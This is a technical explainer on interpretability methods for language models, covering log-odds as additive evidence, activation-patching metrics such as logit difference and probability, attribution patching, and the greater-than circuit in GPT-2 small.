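Addition is convenient for a transformer, and under one condition it is also the correct way to combine evidence. Let $A$ and $B$ be two possible answers, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ two pieces of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing both:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(B \mid E_1, E_2)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid A)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid B)}$$

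The condition is that the two pieces of evidence are independent given the answer. This doesn't mean they are unrelated. Two good sources will often agree, since both depend on the truth. It means that once the answer is known, one piece of evidence gives no further information about the other. The last fraction then splits into a product of two fractions, one for each piece of evidence, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

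$$L_{12} = L_0 + w_1 + w_2, \qquad w_i = \log \frac{P(E_i \mid A)}{P(E_i \mid B)}$$

$L_0$ is the log-odds before any evidence (the prior log-odds), and $L_{12}$ is the log-odds after both pieces. Statisticians call $w_i$ the weight of evidence. *The Mathematics of Questions* (2025) gives the same rule for a proposition and its negation, and requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent both when the proposition is true and when it is false.

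With only the first piece of evidence, the log-odds would be $L_1 = L_0 + w_1$, so $w_1$ is the shift $L_1 - L_0$. The same holds for the second. The combined log-odds are therefore the prior plus each source's shift from it:

$$L_{12} = L_0 + (L_1 - L_0) + (L_2 - L_0)$$

A simpler version of the rule adds the log-odds that each source would give on its own, $L_1 + L_2$. This is correct only when the prior odds are even ($L_0 = 0$). Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and each of two independent tests alone would raise the probability to 50%. Each test multiplies the odds by 9, from 1:9 to 1:1, so together they raise the odds to 9:1, or 90%. The simpler rule adds two log-odds of zero and gets 50%, because adding them counts the low base rate twice.

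In the three-token example the prior is even, so each source's logits are also its shifts. If "France" started 1 nat ahead because it is a more common word, the model would have to count that lead once, and "Italy" would beat "France" by −1 + 2 + 0 = 1 nat. If each source instead gave a complete prediction that included the prior, adding the predictions would count that lead twice and leave the two tokens tied.

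The same reasoning applies to a whole vocabulary. If a token's logit is the log of its prior probability plus the log probability of each piece of evidence given that token, the softmax returns exactly the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. The direct path from embedding to unembedding, which approximates how often each token follows the current one, can supply part of the prior. Heads and MLPs can then add the terms for the evidence.

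### One scale for heads, features and steering

A shift of 1 nat multiplies the odds between two tokens by $e$, or about 2.7, whatever the starting odds, although the resulting change in probability varies with the starting point. Researchers can therefore rank components by how much they change the odds, even when the model's confidence differs between prompts. The comparison is imperfect because the divisor in the final normalisation varies slightly between prompts, as Chughtai and colleagues note.

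A learned feature's direct contribution to a logit difference is proportional to its activation, so its effect on the odds is exponential. If a feature doubles the odds of "Italy" over "France", it would multiply them by 2⁵ = 32 at five times the activation, and by only about 1.4 at half the activation. This may be one reason why texts that activate a feature weakly are often harder to interpret than those that activate it strongly.

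This exponential rule is exact only for a feature's direct contribution, with the normalisation held fixed. It works best for features in the last layers, because earlier features also act through later components, which can amplify or cancel the effect.

Steering tests how far this proportionality extends. To steer a model, researchers add a fixed vector to the residual stream, usually in a middle layer, and adjust its size. The vector then passes through several nonlinear layers, so the architecture doesn't guarantee that doubling it doubles the shift in log-odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured the relationship, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model whether it would say various statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and put up to 128 example answers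 from that persona in the prompt. They fitted the log-odds of an answer that matched the persona with

$$L = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the starting log-odds, $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples, and $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants.

This formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit. Steering and examples therefore add on the log-odds scale, while the probability follows an S-shaped curve. Near the middle of the curve, a few more examples or slightly stronger steering can change the model's usual answer. Bigelow and colleagues predicted the number of examples at which this happened, with a correlation of 0.97. The formula failed at large steering strengths, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The fit also used average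 behaviour over many questions, so individual answers may follow it less closely.

### Adding logits and pooling evidence correctly

A transformer adds logits because of its architecture, and would do so even with random weights. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) likewise attributes the additive picture to the residual connections, the additions that form the residual stream. Whether the network pools evidence correctly, so that the sum matches what Bayes' rule would give, is a separate question. The answer depends on what the network has learned, and only experiments can settle it.

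One reason to expect models to pool evidence correctly, at least some of the time, is that cross-entropy loss is lowest when their probabilities match the true ones. If a text contains pieces of evidence that are independent given the answer, the ideal logits are a sum with one term for each piece. Separate groups of components, or parallel circuits, can then compute the terms, and the residual stream adds them. Small networks trained on modular addition seem to work this way. But this argument is informal, and it weakens whenever one group uses another's output or two groups use the same information.

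When two heads carry the same information, the model can count it twice. Suppose both copy the same fact about the Colosseum and each adds 2 nats to "Italy". The odds of "Italy" over "France" rise by a factor of 55 instead of 7.4, although the second head has added no new evidence. Training can compensate by making each head add only 1 nat. The total would then be right, but each head's contribution would be half the weight of the evidence it carries. So although a contribution in nats measures an effect on the odds, it measures evidence only if the sources are independent and the model weights them correctly.

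The Colosseum prompt contains this kind of overlap. Earlier heads may already have copied information about the Colosseum to the tokens of "is in the country of" by the time the model reaches the last position. Chughtai and colleagues tested for this by blocking attention from the relation's tokens, except the last one, to the subject. Among the tokens that head 23.22 raised by attending to the relation, "Italy" then fell from first to 16th, so some of the apparent evidence from the relation had come from the subject. Across 18 combinations of head and prompt, the right answer fell in the ranking in 11, rose in three and did not move in four.

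The overlap was stronger in the larger Pythia-6.9b. One of its relation heads raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation, and blocking the earlier transfer removed this preference. Splitting a head's output by source token therefore shows where the head picked up the information, which may not be where it originated. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), a study of questions with several right answers, found that most heads helped both to promote answers and to suppress tokens, so these two processes may not be separate either.

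Dependence can also make a sum too small. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate additivity with a network that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. It adds 1 to "true" if the number is divisible by 2, adds another 1 if it is divisible by 3, and always adds 1.5 to "false". "True" wins only when both conditions hold, so the network always ranks the answers correctly. But for a multiple of 6, the log-odds of "true" are only 0.5, so the network gives it a probability of 62% even though the answer is certain.

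Using the proper weight of evidence for each condition would not fix this. The prior odds are 1:5. Every multiple of 6 is even, compared with two fifths of other numbers, so being even multiplies the odds by 2.5. Being divisible by 3 multiplies them by 5. That gives odds of 2.5 to 1, or 71%, which is still too low because the two conditions aren't independent among numbers that aren't multiples of 6. None of those numbers satisfies both.

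Researchers have also tested how well whole models pool evidence from a prompt. These tests compare a model's answers with a known standard, but they don't show how its internal components share information. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models three reports from each of two sources about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated how strongly the errors of reports from one source were correlated, so the researchers could calculate the exact answer. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three if their errors are independent and as one if they are copies. With even prior odds, one report justifies a probability of 65%, while treating three copies as independent gives 86%.

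Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the reports almost exactly the right weight at intermediate levels of correlation, for example 1.70 when the correct value was 1.702. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies of a report as about 2.9 separate reports. At the intermediate levels, GPT-6 Luna gave agreeing reports less weight than a single report deserved. The two accurate models could reason before answering, while Shao and colleagues ran the other two with reasoning switched off. The accurate results may therefore come from explicit calculation rather than from combining the evidence well in a single pass through the network.

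Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested how models combine new evidence with a prior of their own. In one example, the model had to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, after a calculator had reported 137. The researchers compared the log-odds between two answers with and without such a report, and fitted the result as

$$L_{\text{after}} = k\,L_{\text{before}} + \text{shift from the report}$$

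Bayes' rule requires $k = 1$, since new evidence should add to the prior without shrinking it. On arithmetic, $k$ was between 0.20 and 0.65, so a model that had favoured its own answer by 4 nats kept 0.8 to 2.6 nats of that lead. Kawada and Kellis found $k$ below 1 in all twelve models and eight subject areas they tested. They also found that several pieces of evidence in sequence shifted the log-odds by less than the sum of their separate effects.

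## When the choice of metric changes the finding: activation patching

Direct logit attribution leaves out the effects a component has through later components. To measure a component's full effect, researchers usually use activation patching, in which they change the component's output and then run the rest of the model. This gives each component a score, and which components score highly can depend on how the researcher measures the model's output.

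### Three runs and a score

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the clean run, a researcher gives the model the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, the vectors it computes along the way. In the corrupted run, the researcher gives it the Colosseum prompt. In the patched run, the researcher gives it the Colosseum prompt again but replaces one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with its value from the clean run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences that need a place to complete them, so the patch mostly doesn't change how the model handles those shared features.

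The researcher repeats the patched run for every component and scores each one. With the logit difference (LD) between "Paris" and "Rome", the usual score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it restored the clean value. If the difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and −1 in the patched run, the score is one third. A patch that pushes the model further from the clean answer gets a negative score.

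A researcher could instead report how much the patch raised the probability of "Paris". Suppose this probability is 0.5 in the clean run and 0.0001 in the corrupted run, and two components each supply half of the gap in log probability. Patching either one alone raises the probability to about 0.007, which closes 1.4% of the gap in probability, while patching both closes the whole gap. A researcher who tested the components one at a time and looked only at probability might dismiss both. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda warns against using probability because any single patch is unlikely to restore more than about half of the difference in log probability, and a patch that restores that much may barely change the probability.

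Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether the model needs them. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, restoring one is enough, but breaking one has no effect because the other still works. If the model needs both, breaking either has an effect, but restoring only one does not.

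### Replacing a word or adding noise

Researchers commonly corrupt a prompt in one of two ways. Token replacement swaps the key words for similar ones with the same number of tokens, as in the Colosseum example. Gaussian noise keeps the prompt but adds large random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens. With noise, the researcher doesn't need to find a matching prompt, but there is no natural wrong answer to compare with the right one, and the model receives inputs unlike any it was trained on.

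Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared both methods under several metrics. To compute the logit difference with noise, they took the wrong answer from the matching replacement prompt. They patched activations only from the clean run into the corrupted run, in models of up to six billion parameters.

Their results on the IOI task suggest that noise does more than remove information. On clean prompts, the name mover heads in GPT-2 small put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" swaps the roles of the two names, and the heads' attention switched to the other name. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads put 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, brought back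 the whole logit difference under token replacement (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it under noise (0.49).

### Where GPT-2 XL looks up a fact

The metric made a large difference when Zhang and Nanda re-examined an influential claim about factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) had argued that models recall facts in their middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject, such as "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in". They had corrupted prompts with noise and used probability as the metric.

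Zhang and Nanda ran 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' datasets through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. On average, the model gave the right answer a probability of 49% and a logit 6.85 higher than that of the paired prompt's answer. Each prompt was used once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one, so the clean prompt's answer typically had a probability well under 1% in the corrupted run. They patched the MLPs in groups of five adjacent layers at each token position, then summed the effects over layers. The table gives the total effect at the last subject token divided by the total at the middle subject tokens.

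| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token has by far the largest effect when measured in probability, as Meng and colleagues had claimed. With logit difference, its lead is small under token replacement, and the middle tokens have a larger effect under noise. Zhang and Nanda saw the same tendency with other group sizes and in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model.

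The exponential in the softmax could produce this pattern. Suppose the right answer starts at a probability of 0.0005, and patching one position adds 4 to the logit difference while patching another adds 2. The first effect is twice as large in logits but about eight times as large in probability.

The logit difference may also distort the comparison. Nanda suspects that a model recognises the Colosseum at the fragment "se", before the word ends, but recognises the Eiffel Tower only at "Tower". A patch at "se" could then raise the logit difference by destroying the information that the prompt is about the Colosseum, which lowers the logit of "Rome" without adding information that favours "Paris". This could inflate the effects at middle tokens under token replacement. But it can't explain the results with noise, where the corrupted prompt never mentions the Colosseum and the ratio still falls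 by more than half when the metric changes.

These results suggest that the concentration on the last subject token is partly an effect of measuring in probability, though they don't establish where GPT-2 XL looks up a fact. The corruption method also affected the results. At the last subject token, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while token replacement produced one that barely stood out under either metric. Across group sizes, the peaks with noise were two to five times as high as those with token replacement.

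Nanda guesses that Meng and colleagues had to patch windows of ten layers because single layers hardly moved the probability. In the original setting, which used noise for corruption and probability as the metric, Zhang and Nanda found that patching three, five or ten layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Some excess is expected because probability is an exponential measure. But they typically found an excess of at least 20% across their combinations of metrics and corruption methods, so interactions between the layers probably contribute too.

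### Negative heads and the floor at zero

Zhang and Nanda also checked whether activation patching would find the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10. They corrupted each of 500 IOI prompts by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then patched one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

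In the corrupted runs, "Mary" had an average probability of 0.03. A probability can't fall below zero, so no patch could lower this average by more than 0.03. The average effect across heads was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015, so a negative head was detected only if it scored below −0.027, two standard deviations below the mean. To do that, it had to reduce the probability of "Mary" to about a tenth of its starting value. Head 11.10 cut the probability by nearly three quarters, or roughly 1.3 nats, but its score of −0.022 missed the threshold. An equally strong effect in favour of "Mary" would have raised the probability to about 0.10, a gain more than twice the threshold for positive heads. Zhang and Nanda detected both negative heads when they used the logit difference.

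A stronger corruption made this floor effect worse. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones, as in "Alice and Bob" followed by "Carol", left "Mary" with a probability of only 0.0005 in the corrupted run. Both negative heads were still detectable in logit difference, but neither was detectable in probability. Adding noise to the second "John" instead left "Mary" at 0.13, which was high enough for both heads to be detectable in probability.

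The floor therefore depends on the experiment as well as the metric. "Mary" has a probability of about 0.48 in the clean run, so patching corrupted activations into that run would leave room for the probability to rise or fall.

Dividing by the starting probability does not fix the problem. Stolfo and colleagues (2023) used relative changes in probability to study arithmetic in GPT-J. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment, they found that tiny probabilities in the denominator greatly exaggerated the differences between layers. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is a relative change of 99, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 is a relative change of only 4. In log probability, the two rises are 4.6 and 1.6 nats.

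With only the second "John" corrupted, every combination of metric and corruption method, including those using the logit difference, missed at least two of the three name movers. Zhang and Nanda then left the second "John" alone and replaced the first two names with random ones. Using the logit difference, they detected all three name movers and both negative heads, but no S-inhibition heads. Using probability, they detected only one name mover. Using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the model's whole output distributions, they detected the three name movers but neither negative head. The choice of tokens to corrupt determined which part of the circuit they could detect, and the metric determined how much of that part they found.

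Zhang and Nanda saw a similar difference in a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. Using token replacement, they flagged seven combinations of head and position with the logit difference and two with probability. Those two were the heads that earlier work had identified as moving the answer to the end of the prompt, so the largest effects showed up with probability but smaller ones did not. Flagging more heads is not always better, though. When they used noise instead of token replacement, they flagged even more heads with the logit difference, but considered those results noisy.

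They recommend token replacement and the logit difference, and generally advise against probability.

### How each measure can mislead

Heimersheim and Nanda compare five metrics and describe how each can fail. Most of these failures appear in an invented example with a vocabulary of "Mary", "John" and 50,000 other tokens, where the other tokens all have a logit of 0. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. The table shows four possible patches to the corrupted run.

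| Run | Logit of Mary | Mary minus John | Score | Log P(Mary) | P(Mary) | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 11 | −3 | 0 | −3.09 | 0.046 | John |
| Patch adds 2 to Mary | 13 | −1 | 0.33 | −1.34 | 0.261 | John |
| Patch takes 2 from John | 11 | −1 | 0.33 | −1.52 | 0.220 | John |
| Patch adds 2 to both | 13 | −3 | 0 | −3.05 | 0.047 | John |
| Patch sets all logits to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −10.82 | 0.00002 | none |
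| Clean | 14 | 3 | 1 | −0.09 | 0.916 | Mary |

The raw logit of "Mary" rises by 2 when a patch adds 2 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John", even though the relative probability of the two names hasn't changed. It stays the same when a patch lowers only the logit of "John", even though this makes "Mary" more likely.

The normalised logit difference gives the highest score to the patch that destroys the output. The corrupted model strongly favours the wrong name, so any patch that gives the two names equal logits moves the difference halfway towards the clean value. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than any other measure, but they acknowledge this weakness and advise checking the logits or log probabilities of the individual answers. In the example, this check reveals the problem, because the log probability of "Mary" falls from −3.09 to −10.82 as the score rises to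 0.50. For the landmark prompts, Nanda also suggests comparing "Paris" with a city that neither prompt calls for, such as Berlin, so that destroying the evidence for "Rome" doesn't raise a patch's score.

Log probability passes the test of total damage, but it can rise either because a patch promoted the right answer or because it suppressed a strong competitor, and these may involve different mechanisms. In the corrupted run, "John" has about 92% of the probability. A patch that removed only "John" would multiply the probability of every other token by about 12, which would add 2.5 nats to the log probability of "Mary" and of 50,000 irrelevant words. Log probability also can't distinguish a head that promotes names in general from one that promotes "Mary", and it saturates once the right answer is nearly certain.

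Probability has these faults too, and its scale is uneven. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the consequences with a patching experiment in GPT-2 medium, using the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumps at around layer 15. The probability jumps at around layer 17 and flattens soon afterwards, although the logit difference rises only modestly at that layer. A researcher might conclude that layer 15 was decisive from rank alone, or layer 17 from probability alone.

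Accuracy measures only whether the right answer has the highest logit. In the table, neither adding 2 to "Mary" nor taking 2 from "John" changes the top token, so neither patch gets credit. Together they would put "Mary" ahead by 1, but if they were applied one after the other, all the credit would go to the second. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for exploring which components matter. It works better for confirming that a proposed circuit as a whole can do the task, because the researcher then wants to know whether the model gets the answer right.

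Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures for every experiment. Running the model takes most of the compute, and extra measures take very little once the logits are available. If the measures agree, they support the finding more strongly than any one of them could alone. If they disagree, the pattern can indicate the cause, as when the logit difference rises while both names' log probabilities fall.

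When the measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda rely most on the logit difference, because components add to it directly. They acknowledge that this reasoning fails for components whose output depends on the logit difference.

### Estimating many patches at once

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every activation tested. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, 2.7 billion separate neuron activations. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced for language models, estimates all the patches from three passes through the network. The researcher runs the clean and corrupted prompts forward once each. A backward pass on the corrupted prompt then gives the gradient, meaning the rate at which the chosen metric $m$ changes with each entry of each activation $a$.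 The estimated effect of patching $a$ is

$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Attribution patching approximates the effect of a patch by assuming that the metric keeps changing at the rate given by its gradient at the starting point. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times as fast as patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

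The chain rule shows where the metric enters:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a} = \sum_t \frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \text{logit}_t} \, \frac{\partial\, \text{logit}_t}{\partial a}$$

The first factor depends on the metric and the second on the network. For the logit difference, the first factor is always 1 for the right answer, −1 for the wrong one and 0 for every other token, so the metric adds no error of its own. For probability and log probability, the first factor changes as the patch moves the logits, but the estimate uses only its starting value.

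The size of this error is easy to calculate when there are only two tokens. Suppose a patch changes the logit difference by 6 and the network itself behaves linearly.

| Logit difference | Measure | True change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to 0 | Logit difference | 6 | 6 |
| −6 to 0 | Log probability | 5.31 | 5.99 |
| −6 to 0 | Probability | 0.498 | 0.015 |
| 6 to 0 | Logit difference | −6 | −6 |
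| 6 to 0 | Log probability | −0.69 | −0.015 |
| 6 to 0 | Probability | −0.498 | −0.015 |

Probability saturates near 0 and near 1, so the estimate is more than thirty times too small whether it is made from the clean prompt or the corrupted one. Log probability saturates only as the probability nears 1, so it gives better estimates from the corrupted prompt than from the clean one.

A saturated metric does less harm if the researcher only wants to rank components. With two tokens, the flat slope shrinks every component's estimate on a given prompt by the same factor, which preserves their order. Averaging over many prompts can change the ranking, however, because prompts on which the model is undecided have steep slopes and dominate the average, while those on which it is confident contribute almost nothing.

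This may help explain why attribution patching worked for Kramár and colleagues with negative log probability. They took gradients on the clean prompt, where the slope is close to zero if the model is confident, but they mainly judged the method by how well it ranked components. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, it found the most important components with less computation than any of the alternatives they tried. They note that the logit difference might have favoured the method because it is linear in the final logits, but that results with this metric depend on which wrong answer is chosen for comparison.

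No choice of metric removes the non-linearity inside the network. The worst omissions that Kramár and colleagues found were often in queries and keys, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Attention weights also come from a softmax, so when a weight is close to 0 or 1, its gradient is almost zero even if the patch would change the weight completely. Their improved version calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the later steps. Omissions also occur when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, because a small error in either can make a substantial total look like zero. To address this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate many times, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time.

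In Nanda's tests on the IOI task, attribution patching gave good estimates for the outputs of individual heads but poor ones for the whole residual stream. A head's output is a small part of the residual stream, so replacing it is a small change, and a straight line approximates the effect reasonably well. Replacing the whole stream is a large change, and the normalisation in each layer and at the end of the model makes its effect harder to approximate. Researchers therefore use attribution patching mainly to draw up a shortlist, which they then check with ordinary patching.

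### Scores in circuit-finding work from 2025 and 2026

Recent circuit-finding work still uses the normalised score, but does not always compute it from the logit difference. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a new method of ranking components on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. For each task they used either a logit difference or a probability difference. They then measured what share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs depended on the highest-ranked heads.

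They compared it with several methods, including three descendants of attribution patching. The basic version, edge attribution patching, uses a single gradient. A second version averages gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs, which is another remedy for saturation. In the two-token example, estimating the change in probability from the average slope over the whole path from −6 to 0 gives the true value, 0.498, instead of 0.015. The third version also averages gradients but replaces the task's metric with Kullback-Leibler divergence. Averaging lets researchers use a curved metric without relying on its slope at a single point, but it requires more passes through the model.

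Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid corrupted prompts because the choice of prompts affects which circuit a method finds. Their method compares gradients across paraphrases of the same prompt and looks for directions that the paraphrases share. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, its ten highest-ranked heads were all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified, as were the top ten from attribution patching with averaged gradients. But researchers still have to choose a task metric to compute the gradients, and the evaluation still relies on patching between clean and corrupted prompts.

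Researchers have also followed the recommendation to use logit differences in other recent work on tasks with one clear wrong answer, including Gao and Gao's labelling task and Datta and colleagues' study of letter counting. These few papers can't establish how common the practice is across the field, and *Beyond Patching* uses probability differences instead.

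## A task with many right answers: comparing years in GPT-2 small

The logit difference suits a task with one right answer and one natural wrong answer. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any two-digit ending above 32 is right and any other is wrong, so there are dozens of each. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes such sentences and scored its answers using probabilities.

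### Adding up the probability of every right answer

GPT-2's tokeniser splits "1732" into "17" and "32", so the model can finish the sentence with a single token. (Hanna and colleagues left out years such as 1700, which the tokeniser keeps whole.) If $s$ is the last two digits of the start year, their main score, the probability difference, is

$$\text{PD} = \sum_{y > s} P(y) - \sum_{y \le s} P(y)$$

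The score runs from −1, when all the probability is on invalid endings, to 1, when it is all on valid ones. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts. Since the probabilities of valid and invalid endings can't total more than 1, valid endings must have had between 82% and 91% of the probability on average.

Hanna and colleagues wanted a score that responds to small changes inside the model. Accuracy does not, and it was already 100%, because the model's top token was a valid ending on every prompt. They also point out that the probability difference usually falls when the model gives more probability to tokens that aren't years, because that leaves less for the right answers. A logit difference between two years would not show this.

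Adding up probabilities also treats valid endings as interchangeable. If a change inside the model moves 0.3 of the probability from "40" to "45", the probability difference stays the same, as it should, because both endings are correct. The logit difference between "40" and an invalid ending would fall. The probability difference is also bounded, so no single prompt can dominate an average over many.

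However, a model that always answered "99" would get a perfect score of 1 without using the start year. Hanna and colleagues therefore added a second measure, cutoff sharpness, which is the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. GPT-2 small averaged 6.0%, so its output depends on the start year.

### Probabilities for the behaviour, logits for the parts

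Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find the responsible components, with corrupted prompts whose start year ends in 01. Almost any ending is valid after such a year, so a component that receives the corrupted prompt should also promote endings that are too early for the original prompt. The circuit they found consists of a few attention heads, which move the start year to the last position, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11, which promote later years.

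When only the circuit's connections carried information from the real prompt and the rest of the model received the corrupted prompt, the probability difference was 72.7%, about nine tenths of the original. Reversing the arrangement lowered it to −36.6%, which means the model gave more probability to invalid endings than to valid ones.

They switched to logits to work out what each component does, multiplying its output by the unembedding. The heads mostly raise the start year itself. That is an invalid ending, but it supplies the number that the later MLPs need. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the years above it, and MLP 11 raises roughly the first fifty of them. No single neuron in MLP 10 does this, but the summed contributions of its ten most important neurons give a rough version of the right pattern. This step relies on the additivity of logits. (It ignores the final normalisation, but Hanna and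 colleagues got the same patterns for MLP 10's neurons, at a different scale, when they patched the direct paths instead.)

### Averaging logits over a set

A researcher who wants an additive score for the whole task could average the logits of the valid endings and subtract the average for the invalid ones. With $V$ for the valid set and $I$ for the invalid set, this is

$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{t \in V} \text{logit}_t - \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t \in I} \text{logit}_t = z \cdot (\bar{u}_V - \bar{u}_I)$$

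where $\bar{u}_V$ and $\bar{u}_I$ are the average unembedding vectors of the two sets. The score is a dot product with a fixed direction, so direct logit attribution works as it does for two names. But every token in a set has the same weight, however unlikely it is. Raising the logit of an ending from −20 to −10 has as much effect on the average as raising another from 0 to 10, although the first change may leave the output practically untouched.

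Summing the logits instead of averaging them causes a further problem. Zhang and Nanda defined the logit difference for this task as the summed logits of later years minus those of earlier years. A start year ending in 45 has 54 later endings and 45 earlier ones, so a head that adds 1 to the logit of every two-digit number raises the score by 9 without favouring later years. Using this score in a patching experiment, they flagged five heads, four of which belong to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found. With the summed probability of the valid endings, they flagged only three, all in the circuit.

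The log-odds of the two sets weight tokens by their probability and are unbounded:

$$\log \frac{P(V)}{P(I)} = \log \sum_{t \in V} e^{\text{logit}_t} - \log \sum_{t \in I} e^{\text{logit}_t}$$

The log normaliser cancels, as it does in an ordinary logit difference. If each set holds one token, the logarithm undoes the exponential and the formula is the logit difference. If a set holds several, the logarithm applies to a sum of exponentials, and the result is a curved function of the residual stream. Its slope with respect to $z$ is

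$$\sum_{t \in V} P(t \mid V)\, u_t - \sum_{t \in I} P(t \mid I)\, u_t$$

Here $P(t \mid V)$ is the token's share of its set's total probability. These shares change whenever the logits change, so researchers have no fixed direction onto which to project each component's output. The components' contributions add up only approximately, and only when the changes in the logits are small enough to leave the shares almost the same.

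### Three scores, three different answers

Suppose the start year ends in 32 and the vocabulary has four tokens. Two are valid: "40", with a logit of 2, and "95", with a logit of −4. "12" is invalid and has a logit of 1. The fourth token is a full stop, which isn't a year and has a logit of 2. The table shows how three separate changes to the logits affect each score.

| Change | Average logit difference | Log-odds | Probability difference |
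|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Raise "95" by 4 | 0.00 | 1.13 | 0.31 |
| Lower "12" by 1 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.41 |
| Lower the full stop by 4 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Before any change, the model gives 42% of the probability to the valid endings and 16% to the invalid one. But the very low logit of "95" pulls the average logit difference below zero, which wrongly suggests that the model prefers the invalid ending.

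The change that matters most is also different for each score. The average logit difference rises most when "95" goes up, although that token's probability only rises from 0.1% to 5.4%. The log-odds rise most when "12" goes down. The probability difference rises most when the full stop goes down, because the probability it loses goes mainly to "40". That change has no effect on how the model compares years. The log-odds are the best score here for studying the comparison itself, while the probability difference is better for studying how often the model completes the sentence correctly.

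The example also shows the curvature of the log-odds. Raising the logit of "95" by 4 adds 0.12 to the log-odds, and raising it by another 4 adds 2.00, because "95" becomes the likelier of the two valid endings during the second increase.

### Choices in recent work

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for using the probability difference as well as the logit difference. Logits can mislead when other tokens absorb much of the probability, and a score between −1 and 1 is easier to compare across prompts. Two of their twelve tasks are versions of greater-than, and two others require a verb that agrees with its subject, with about 1,100 pairs of singular and plural verbs as possible answers. For all four tasks, they sum probabilities over sets of answers. They describe the logit difference as only an approximation for these tasks, since for greater-than it has to compare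 two particular endings, the first valid year and "01".

A bounded score can still give unstable results after normalisation. On the greater-than tasks in Pythia-160M, the share of the clean-to-corrupted gap that remained after patching went above 1.5 and below −0.5, even for heads ranked at random. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to dividing by a very small gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The same tasks gave stable results in GPT-2 small.

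*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) follows a similar rule, using the logit difference for tasks with one right and one wrong token and the probability difference for the rest. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which traces how models distinguish living things from objects, instead uses the average logit difference over its full word lists. The researchers compared this measure with a version limited to the highest-scoring words and with a difference in average probability. They considered the risk that irrelevant words with low logits could dilute the full average, but chose it because it covered the complete lists, was stable across models and did not compress the differences as probability did. This choice is reasonable for testing whether a model promotes living things as a category, but would be weaker for predicting which word comes next.

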